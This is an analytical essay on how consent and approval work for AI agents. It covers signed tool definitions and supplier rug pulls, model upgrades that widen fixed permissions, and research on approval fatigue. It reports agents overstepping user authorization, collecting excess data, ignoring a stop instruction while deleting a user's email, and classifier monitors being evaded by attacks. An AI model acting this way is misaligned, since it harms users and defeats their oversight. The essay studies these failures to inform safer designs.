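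Signatures protect well against impostors and against attackers who can alter a definition but don't have the supplier's key. For example, an application that had Postmark's real public key could have rejected a package that merely used Postmark's name. Signatures offer much less protection against the supplier itself, or against someone who has stolen its key, since either can sign a harmful definition correctly. The user then has to notice the problem when the application asks for approval again.

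Changed code on a server is again the hardest case. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the definition include a fingerprint of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests a service accepts and the responses it returns. If the service starts to accept a new kind of request, the contract changes and so does the fingerprint. But a service can keep the same contract and do something different with the data. Their example of a rug pull is a wallpaper tool whose supplier changes the server's code to search the user's documents, while still labelling the tool version 1.0. If the supplier also left the definition and contract unchanged, every signature would still be valid.

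The project's design document, *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, claims that the scheme prevents silent modifications. This is true of changes to a tool's definition but not of changes to its behaviour. In one version, a separate identity service would detect a tool that exceeds its permissions, but according to the document, this works only if the service or the application can check the operation itself.

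Bhatt and colleagues also want software to check each call against a written policy when the call is made, based on the tool, the action, its target and the circumstances. A policy that let the mail tool only read and move messages would block a request to send one, even if the tool's new definition allowed sending. This nearly closes the gap between check and use, but only if every request passes through the policy software and the software receives accurate information. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that suppliers have to manage keys, that the checks take time, and that the scheme is of little use until many suppliers and applications adopt it.

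The proposal is unclear about which changes to a tool's definition require a new version, and so a new approval. In one passage, any change does. In another, only changes to "security-relevant aspects" do, with permissions and inputs as the examples. Under the first rule, every user would have to approve the tool again even if the supplier only corrected a comma. The second could let a supplier rewrite the tool's description without anyone's approval, even though the model relies on that description to decide how to use the tool.

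### Identical definitions and acceptable changes

That uncertainty arises because security and consent are different. Software can check whether a tool's definition is identical to the one a person approved, but consent depends on whether a change matters to that person. They may care about a change that leaves the definition untouched, or not care about one that alters it.

Cursor asks for approval again after an extra space is added, even though that change matters to nobody. Its makers had good reason to choose a strict rule, because an attacker could exploit any exception, and a rule that covers every change avoids disputes about which changes count. But the prompt doesn't mean that the user's earlier consent has expired. If the supplier of a mail tool corrects a spelling mistake and the application blocks the tool, the assistant still has its owner's permission to sort their email, although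 the application has stopped relying on its record of that permission.

In other cases, the tool stays the same but the circumstances of its use change in ways that matter. The mail tool's fingerprint did not change when the owner connected a payment account in May, and it would not change if the mailbox began to receive medical results. The rise in the ticket price from $500 to $700 is a smaller example of the same problem.

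The TOCTOU literature also assumes that the original check was correct. This is reasonable in the Unix case, because the operating system has a definite record of who may write to which file. A person's approval is less reliable. The person may have misread the prompt, or the tool may have been harmful from the start. Pinning keeps the tool as it was when the person approved it, but it doesn't make a bad approval valid. Someone who first installed `postmark-mcp` at version 1.0.16 and pinned it would have kept the malicious version.

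Repeating a check also takes a computer little time. The browser monitor takes less than a twentieth of a second, and it works as well on the thousandth page as on the first. People become less attentive with repetition, so an application that asks the user about every failed comparison uses up their attention, which the security literature rarely has to account for.

Fingerprints have one advantage over the notices that biobanks send to donors, because they can reveal changes to a tool's definition without relying on an honest account of them. They are a good way to find changes as long as something else determines which ones the person should hear about. Software could do part of this work by sorting the differences. The application should ask the owner about a new permission to send, a new input for a recipient's address or a new destination for the data, since each would let the tool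 do something that needs the owner's permission. It would not need to ask about a corrected spelling mistake. A rewritten description is harder to classify, because a small change of wording can alter what the model does with the tool, and someone independent of the supplier would have to read it.

The application should also compare each new definition with the last one the owner approved, not with the version just before it. Otherwise a supplier could change the tool in twenty small steps, each too minor to mention, and end up with a tool the owner would have refused.

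## When the tools stay the same and the agent changes

Comparing tool definitions doesn't detect changes to the agent itself. If the company behind an email assistant replaces its model, the owner's tools and saved permissions stay the same and every fingerprint still matches, but the assistant may now be able to do much more with those tools and permissions.

### How a fixed permission comes to allow more

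A permission gives access, and what someone can do with that access depends on their skill. A trainee and an experienced auditor may have the same right to look through a company's accounts, but the auditor is far more likely to find fraud.

The clearest case is permission to run programs. A Claude Code rule such as `Bash(python:*)` allows any Python program, including whatever the model can write. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and that many of those rules were about as broad as this one. When a better model arrives, the rule stays the same, but the agent can write and run programs that the old model couldn't.

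Models have improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model, released in November 2026, succeeded on 41.3%.

Some of the rise may come from better software around the models, so comparing one version with the next is safer. The same table gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1. A user who moved to the new version without changing any settings gave the old permissions to an agent that could complete more than twice as many of these projects. The gains were uneven, though. The score rose from 31.4% to 51.4% on a test of business workflows, but only from 83.5% to 89.3% on a test of operating a computer. An approver could not tell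 from any single score how much more a particular permission now allows.

An agent may also use a permission more often. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents it starts to do parts of a task. If the subagents share its permissions, one person's approval covers the actions of all of them.

Suppose that in January the email assistant could sort messages but lost track of anything longer than a short thread. By June its new model can read ten years of mail and work out the owner's debts, illnesses and quarrels. Each step is still reading, which the owner permitted. But neither side could reasonably have understood the January permission to include building such a profile, partly because the assistant couldn't have built one. Its lack of skill was an unwritten limit on what it could do. The January approval therefore doesn't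 cover the profile, though it still covers sorting the same newsletters more accurately.

People easily overlook limits of this kind because they seldom forbid an agent from doing what it can't do anyway. Someone might connect a payment account to an assistant that isn't capable enough to make payments, then forget the account is connected.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

Greater skill would matter less if agents reliably did only what people asked. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents did something the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of test runs.

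They collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and developed them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel and finance. For each task, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would go beyond it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account has overstepped, even if it then finds the right fix.

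The test environment did not block the forbidden actions, and every task could be completed without them. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered where the limit was. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). Each of the 24 combinations attempted every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the recordings, and it agreed with a human about overstepping in 97 of the 100 sampled.

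The tasks come from situations that had already gone wrong for somebody, so 19.2% isn't the rate in everyday use. The true rate on these tasks may be higher, because the judge counted only actions the researchers had listed in advance.

On average, the four models overstepped in 15.4% to 23.7% of runs, so replacing one with another could raise the rate by about half or cut it by about a third, even with the same tools and instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol also overstepped more often in Anthropic's harness (18.9% of runs) than in OpenAI's (13.5%), so an update to the harness might change how an agent behaves even if the model stays the same.

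Zhang and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't by itself keep an agent within its authority. Their results support this, since 19.1% of the runs that completed the task also included an overstep. They also found no correlation between how many tasks a combination completed and how often it overstepped, but this is weaker evidence because three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, leaving little difference in capability to compare. Whether more capable models overstep more or less often is still unknown. More reasoning effort hardly changed the overall rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high.

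Most of the oversteps happened without an attacker. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the rest. Asking may have prevented some oversteps, or the agents may have asked mainly in runs where they were already being careful.

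*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 25,207 runs of 13 models, again with no attacker. The most common fault was collecting more data than the agent was allowed to, early in the task. In a separate group of cases, agents went beyond the task or its time limit later in the run. A mailbox owner would find it hard to notice the first fault, because reading too much doesn't leave a sent message behind.

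### A new model that is more capable and better behaved

A replacement can also make an agent safer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is better than earlier models at finding software flaws and less likely to break out of a closed test environment.

It seems odd to require new consent for a change that protects the person who consented. American agency law would rarely require it, because a supplier has no reason to think the owner would object to a safer assistant. The biobank commentators took a similar view of minor changes that add no risk or concern. The European guidance, at least as worded, is stricter, because its test is how much the processing has changed, with no exception for improvements.

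But a better-behaved agent isn't always less risky. The expected harm per task is the chance of an overstep multiplied by the average harm per overstep. Suppose the old assistant overstepped in four tasks out of a thousand, at an average cost of $10. The new one oversteps in two out of a thousand, but it is skilled enough to make payments, and its average overstep costs $50. The expected cost per task then rises from 4 cents to 10 cents, although the assistant oversteps half as often.

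An owner may also object for reasons unrelated to risk. In the survey of British research volunteers, a change of researcher put off more people than a change of disease. An owner might similarly dislike the company that made the new model, or how the model was trained.

Asking for approval again can do harm when the new model is safer. If the supplier keeps the old model running until the owner answers, everyone who ignores the prompt stays with the riskier agent. When a change makes the same actions safer, it is better for the supplier to make it, tell owners and let them object. The supplier still has to ask before letting the assistant take new kinds of action, such as sending mail, though the owner might agree because the assistant now behaves more safely.

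Pinning an approval to a particular model would be one way to make sure people know when that model is replaced. This is harder than pinning a tool, because a service may use more than one model. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually handles it instead. An approval pinned strictly to Fable 5.2 would then fail, even though the substitution is meant to limit risk.

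### An agent that loses its instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs superintelligence alignment and safety research at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her inbox. Fortune (2026) reports that she had told it to "Confirm before acting", but it began rapidly deleting her email. She told it several times to stop, but it continued until she shut it down at the computer it was running on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

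Yue's explanation is that her large inbox filled the context window, which is the amount of text a model can work with at once. The software then compressed the earlier text to make room, a step known as compaction, and lost her instruction to wait. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she adds that she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed one.

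The blog SmarterArticles (2026) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox, and that when Yue asked the agent afterwards, it replied that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. The reply casts some doubt on her explanation, though a model's account of why it did something is weak evidence. If the agent still had the instruction, its action was an ordinary overstep like those Zhang and colleagues counted.

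On either explanation, the tools and permissions were the same as before. The relevant change was in the data, since Yue's real inbox held much more mail than the test one. Her approval had never covered the deletions. Asking for her consent again beforehand would only have produced the same instruction, which the agent could have lost in the same way.

The limit failed because it existed only as a sentence in the agent's working text, while the agent's mailbox access allowed deletion throughout. Important conditions should be kept where the agent's software can't compress them. The application could require confirmation for every deletion, as Claude Code's "ask" rules do for the commands they match, or the mailbox provider could issue a token that doesn't permit deletion. If a condition can only be expressed in plain language, the application could store it separately and add it back in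 full after each compaction, though the agent could still ignore it.

When she told the agent to stop, she immediately withdrew whatever permission it had. But the agent's access did not depend on her permission, so the withdrawal had no effect until she reached the machine.

### A provider that changes who reviews actions

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in auto mode by default. In this mode, a software classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of most approval prompts. Anthropic had announced the change a week earlier, and the change applied differently to different groups of users.

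| Who | What happened |
|---|---|
| Individual and Team users who had never set a default | They received a notice in the product, and new sessions started in auto mode |
| Users who had set a different default | Some saw a one-time question about switching |
| Users with a pinned default, and teams whose administrator had set one | Nothing changed |
| Enterprise customers, and developers using Claude through the API or a cloud provider | Auto mode stayed optional for the time being, with Enterprise administrators to be told before that changed |

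On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on individual and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would still get an email before auto mode became the default for their organisations.

Anthropic's main reason is safety. In its own test, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. Auto mode is also stricter than some users' settings, because it suspends rules as broad as `Bash(python:*)`, which would let commands skip the classifier, until the user leaves the mode. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

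The classifier makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, devised attacks to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were a harder test than ordinary use. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

A prompt before each action lets the user veto it. Auto mode gives most of that power to a classifier that Anthropic supplies. Even if the classifier is the better reviewer, this changes who decides, and evidence about safety can't show whether the user agreed to that. Anthropic respected the choices that people had recorded, but assumed that everyone who hadn't recorded one had no preference.

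The study of couples' genetic screening gives reason to doubt that inference. Far more people answered its optional questions when they didn't have to open a separate page to find them. Someone who leaves a setting alone may likewise never have seen it. A one-time question at the start of a session would have reached the same people as the notice and given Anthropic an actual answer. The notice is a reasonable substitute when the agent's work is easy to undo, because users can switch back with a single keyboard shortcut. It is a poor substitute when the agent can reach customers' data and the user clicked the notice away.

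Anthropic also changes the classifier. The recent additions it lists include rules about where an agent may send confidential information. Someone who accepted auto mode in August therefore gave one-time approval to a classifier that Anthropic would keep revising.

### Approving future changes in advance

Medical regulators face a similar problem when a manufacturer retrains the software in a device they have already cleared. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application for each one, as the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out.

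A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the reason for it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the software, measure its performance and release the update. The FDA expects the plan to be specific and to set the pass marks in advance, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

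The manufacturer also has duties after release. According to the FDA Group, a consultancy, the protocol covers informing and training users and monitoring the device in use. The guidance also covers labelling, quality controls and when a change still needs a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

The guidance for devices that use AI is final, but a wider version for all devices was still a draft in May 2026. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since finalised principles for regulators elsewhere that want to adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

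The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies a comparable idea to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A provider must assess such a system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

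An ordinary email assistant is unlikely to be a high-risk system, so the European rule wouldn't usually apply to it. The rule would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, because fewer changes depart from a broadly stated purpose. If the provider describes the purpose as helping with any office task, that purpose stays the same even when the model becomes able to negotiate contracts.

### Planning for abilities that nobody foresaw

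A change control plan suits a device with a definite job. The manufacturer of software that looks for fractures on X-rays can promise to retrain it on new images and to release the new version only if it still finds a fixed share of the fractures. Listing the modifications to a general-purpose agent is much harder. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A plan for the previous version is unlikely to have listed these as intended changes, with a test and a pass mark for each.

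The FDA has begun to consider this difficulty. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which it says may bring "unique risks" (FDA (2026)). According to the law firm Hall Render (2026), the features the FDA identifies in these products include open-ended inputs, many different subtasks, and changes through updates to the underlying model. A device's manufacturer might not control those updates, just as an assistant's owner does not.

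The paper suggests a "competency assessment" loosely based on how physicians train. According to the law firm Katten, a product would go through benchmark tests and then be confirmed in clinical use. Medical schools can't list everything a doctor will do either, so they test for competence and extend a trainee's independence in stages. The paper also suggests matching the strictness of regulation to how clinically important a function is and how independently it acts. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a scale for this that runs from giving information to acting without supervision.

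According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a company could also submit a file about a model for manufacturers to use, but the file wouldn't authorise the model for any particular device. The same principle makes sense for agents. Evidence that a model is generally safe can support an approval, but the owner still has to decide what the model may do in their mailbox.

These are early proposals. Innolitics stresses that the paper isn't guidance and doesn't change policy. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

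A plan for an agent could avoid predicting abilities by describing permitted actions instead. A new model may be able to do things that nobody imagined, but "never send a message" means the same whichever model is running. For the email assistant, the supplier might write the three parts like this:

| Part of the plan | What it could contain for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | New models may replace the old one in order to sort and draft more accurately. No replacement may add sending, deleting or paying |
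| Modification protocol | A fixed set of test tasks, a maximum rate of overstepping, and a gradual release that the supplier stops if the rate rises |
| Impact assessment | What a mistake could cost the owner and the people who write to them, and how the owner can undo it |

The tests could resemble those of Zhang and colleagues, but even a perfect score would not rule out occasional overstepping. A model that oversteps in 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test tasks without overstepping, since 0.99 to the power 300 is roughly 0.05. A perfect score on 300 tasks is therefore good evidence against rates much above 1%, but not against lower ones. An assistant with a 1% rate that handles fifty tasks a day would overstep about every other day. Most owners could tolerate that if the mistake is a newsletter in the wrong folder, but not if it is a payment. For serious actions, a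 limit that the mailbox provider or the bank enforces gives better protection than any practicable number of tests.

Like any broad approval, the plan would also need an independent reviewer. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before any patient relies on it. Without a similar check, a supplier of email assistants would be the only one reviewing its own plan.

Describing actions works well for sorting, sending and paying, which software can tell apart. It works less well for reading, because the assistant can make the same request to the mailbox to file a bill or to build a profile of the mailbox's owner. The plan could limit how much mail the assistant opens for each task and what it may store afterwards. These limits would also address the excessive data collection that *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* found.

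It works worst for permission to run programs. "May run Python" covers almost anything a computer can do, and a better model can do more of it. A plan for a programming agent would have to restrict the surroundings instead, by fixing which files the programs can reach, which outside services they can contact and how much they can spend. If the supplier can't set such limits in advance, it can't describe what a future model will do with the permission, and approving all future versions would amount to blanket consent.

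## What repeated approval requests do to attention

If a supplier can't describe in advance what an agent will do with a permission, it can instead ask the user for approval each time. This protects the user only as long as they keep thinking about each request.

### Consent given by habit

Ploug and Holm (2012), in *Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent*, encountered this problem while studying Denmark's national record of patients' medicines. They ranked ways of asking for consent by how much control each gave the patient. Asking before every entry in the record, and again before every use of it, gave the most control. But it also requires asking most often, and people who face the same question repeatedly may start to agree out of habit.

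Ploug and Holm call such consent an "unreflected, habitual act". In their view, consent protects people because they consider whether someone else's proposal fits their own goals and values. A person who agrees by habit hasn't considered this, so their consent doesn't protect them in this way. Asking more often can therefore make each answer less protective, which gives someone who cares about autonomy a reason to ask less often.

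Using software installation as an example, they suggest four causes: the terms are too long to take in, the requests are frequent, people badly want the software, and they expect the terms to be reasonable. Developers whose agents ask to run a long command are in much the same position, because they have a task to finish and have already seen many harmless requests.

Whether a habitual click is valid consent depends on the account of validity. Someone who clicks without reading doesn't understand even a basic description of the action, so the click fails the more lenient version of the information condition. Dougherty's account starts from what the company owed the user. A company that explained the action clearly may be able to rely on the click, but its claim is weaker if it put the one important question among hundreds of trivial ones. If an earlier approval already covers the action,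 a habitual click doesn't matter because no new consent is needed.

Ploug and Holm acknowledged that their claim still needed evidence, though some already existed for older technology. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies. In the first, from 2010, people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. In the second, from 2012, few Android users attended to or understood the permission screens shown at installation. Researchers have since tested AI agents' approval prompts directly.

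### A dangerous command among harmless ones

For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

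Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic adds that only the classifier blocked 800 and only the testers blocked 6, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
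| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the classifier and the testers together would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed instead of 6. However, these testers were answering every prompt, and people who saw only the few cases that a classifier flagged as uncertain might do better.

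The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because even early on, about five in six testers approved the command. If testers had kept blocking at the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143.

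The setting may have made people careless, because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic was also justifying its decision to make auto mode the default, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this experiment. That matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of a separate set of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. Anthropic concedes in the same post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

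The day after the August study appeared, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his blog that approval fatigue is real and that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

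*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) provides independent evidence from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught 66% of the threats, far more than Anthropic's testers did. But the players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about a third of the commands, and they had no other work to do. The two results suggest that many people can recognise a dangerous command but don't notice it when it is rare and they are busy with something else.

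The players were best at spotting commands that looked destructive, missing only 12% of the most obvious ones. They missed 35% of the commands that went beyond the task, such as one that read a file of passwords. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 65% approved even though a log just above the prompt showed that the script behind it sent data to an outside address. Players also blocked a harmless command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. They missed more towards the end of a game, but the time pressure also increased.

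### How much a click reveals

A click on "Allow" is good evidence of agreement only if people who disagree tend not to click it. Suppose an email assistant asks to send a message in its owner's name, and half of all owners would object if they thought about it. Suppose also that owners who agree always click "Allow", and those who would object click it 95% of the time, as the testers did late in a session. Then 1 / (1 + 0.95), or about 51%, of the clicks come from owners who agree, compared with 50% of owners overall.

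The testers' error rate may not carry over to mailboxes, but the calculation shows why a company can't treat all clicks alike. If the scope of an approval depends on what both sides could reasonably have understood, then what the company knows about its users' habits is part of the evidence. A company that knows most people click without reading has less reason to believe that a particular click permits something new.

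The same reasoning doesn't weaken refusals, because someone who presses "Deny" by habit still hasn't given the agent permission.

### How people deal with prompts at work

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code (93% in an earlier post). It takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The rate is weak evidence by itself, because an agent mostly asks to do what its user has just requested. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts, and someone who never looked would approve 100%. The planted command is a better test because the researchers knew the right answer.

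Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so the manual sessions may have been riskier from the start.

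Many people get rid of the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Some of these users may have granted lasting permission only to stop the prompts, without deciding that the agent should have it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle the prompts. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits:

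- 47.7% said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6% said they skimmed them;
- 20.6% said they approved by default;
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

One interviewee worried about the requests at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar ones. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Deadlines also reduced attention. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they would just test the result without reading anything.

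These answers are self-reported, and the volunteers may have had stronger views about permissions than most users. In another question, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, yet only 14% of testers blocked a dangerous command. Some of that gap may arise because the survey respondents and the testers were different groups, but people probably also overestimate how careful they are. Their attention seems to depend on the request. About three-quarters said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when the request was unexpected. Nearly all were more comfortable granting read-only access, so an assistant that reads too much of a mailbox would get little scrutiny.

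Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of a settled preference. Software that learns from past clicks may therefore turn a habit into a permanent permission, for example if it stops asking after its user approves a hundred messages.

### When review fails

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that damaged or leaked files, gives some idea of what can follow. It draws on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from the software site GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its labels.

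Failures in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases. In 80, people had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for them to judge; some cases involved both. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another case, even an attentive user could have approved the prompt, because it showed `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

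The reports can't show how often review fails, because people seldom report cases where they read a prompt and prevented the damage. They do show that failed review was only one of several causes. Zhong and colleagues found that the model contributed to 168 of the cases and the software around it to 218. Closer attention from users would not have fixed a command filter that blocked one way of deleting a file and allowed another.

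### Fewer and larger decisions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. One possible explanation is that people are more attentive when an agent asks them fewer and larger questions.

Attention isn't the only possible explanation. A plan is a draft, so rejecting it may just be the easiest way to ask for a change, whereas a single command is often a step towards something the user already wants. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to look at it before the agent acts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and file changes come with the richest information, while most approval prompts show one line containing the raw command. A fairer comparison would be to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people notice it.

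Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of information more directly. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices, which nobody could tell from the request alone.

They assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of the prompt. Each person judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

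| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

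People given the least detailed prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this after only twelve decisions. These people lacked the facts they needed. Organising the facts may have helped further, but Hossain and colleagues can't rule out that chance explains this last improvement. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although such requests were far more common than they would be in ordinary work.

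Better prompts also take longer to read. At these speeds, fifty bare prompts would take about 14 minutes and fifty of the fullest, best organised ones about 28. Few people would accept that several times a day, so an application that uses informative prompts has to ask less often.

Asking less often doesn't guarantee more care, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. A second group, which saw only ten prompts because a model had let the other eight actions through, approved 46.1%. A third group first set an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each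 of four kinds of action. They saw about 11 prompts each and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

The third group's figure is partly explained by people who chose "never" for an action. They blocked it in advance and saw no prompt, which removed some of the prompts people were most likely to refuse. An approval in this study also wasn't necessarily a lapse of attention. Someone who reads that the agent wants to add $12 travel insurance and approves because they like the idea has given it a new permission. But the results contain no evidence that cutting the number of prompts from 18 to about ten made people stricter. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling highly in control, so a feeling of control is a poor guide to how much an approval system protects people.

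People may defer to an agent on large decisions too. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers had randomly assigned Claude Code to favour one option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. They weren't necessarily wrong, because judgement calls like these can have more than one reasonable answer. But an agent that proposes a plan also influences how its user judges the plan, and a single approval then covers every step.

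Some people who stop reviewing each request still pay attention to what the agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which a count of answered prompts would not show. This works only while the person is watching, and only for actions they can stop or undo in time.

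Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them together at the end of the task and makes them permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed fewer answers from the user. The system still requires the user's approval before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. A mail application could similarly save an assistant's replies as drafts for the user to review in one sitting, but no reply could go out until then.

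### Requests that come a few times a year

All of these results come from prompts that people answer many times in a session, or from a short series of simulated decisions. None of the studies tested how people respond when, after months of ordinary use, they are asked to approve an important new ability in a tool. We therefore can't use the 5% and 14% from Anthropic's experiment to predict how many mailbox owners would notice such a request. Research participants who heard from a biobank after several years weren't answering by habit, but many never replied.

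Ploug and Holm's four causes are a better guide to what might happen. Asking only twice a year eliminates the high frequency. Each request can be short because it explains only one change. The wish to get on with a task is harder to remove, since an owner who needs the assistant now will probably click whatever gets it working. The application can reduce that pressure by keeping the new ability switched off and letting the assistant keep sorting mail until the owner answers.

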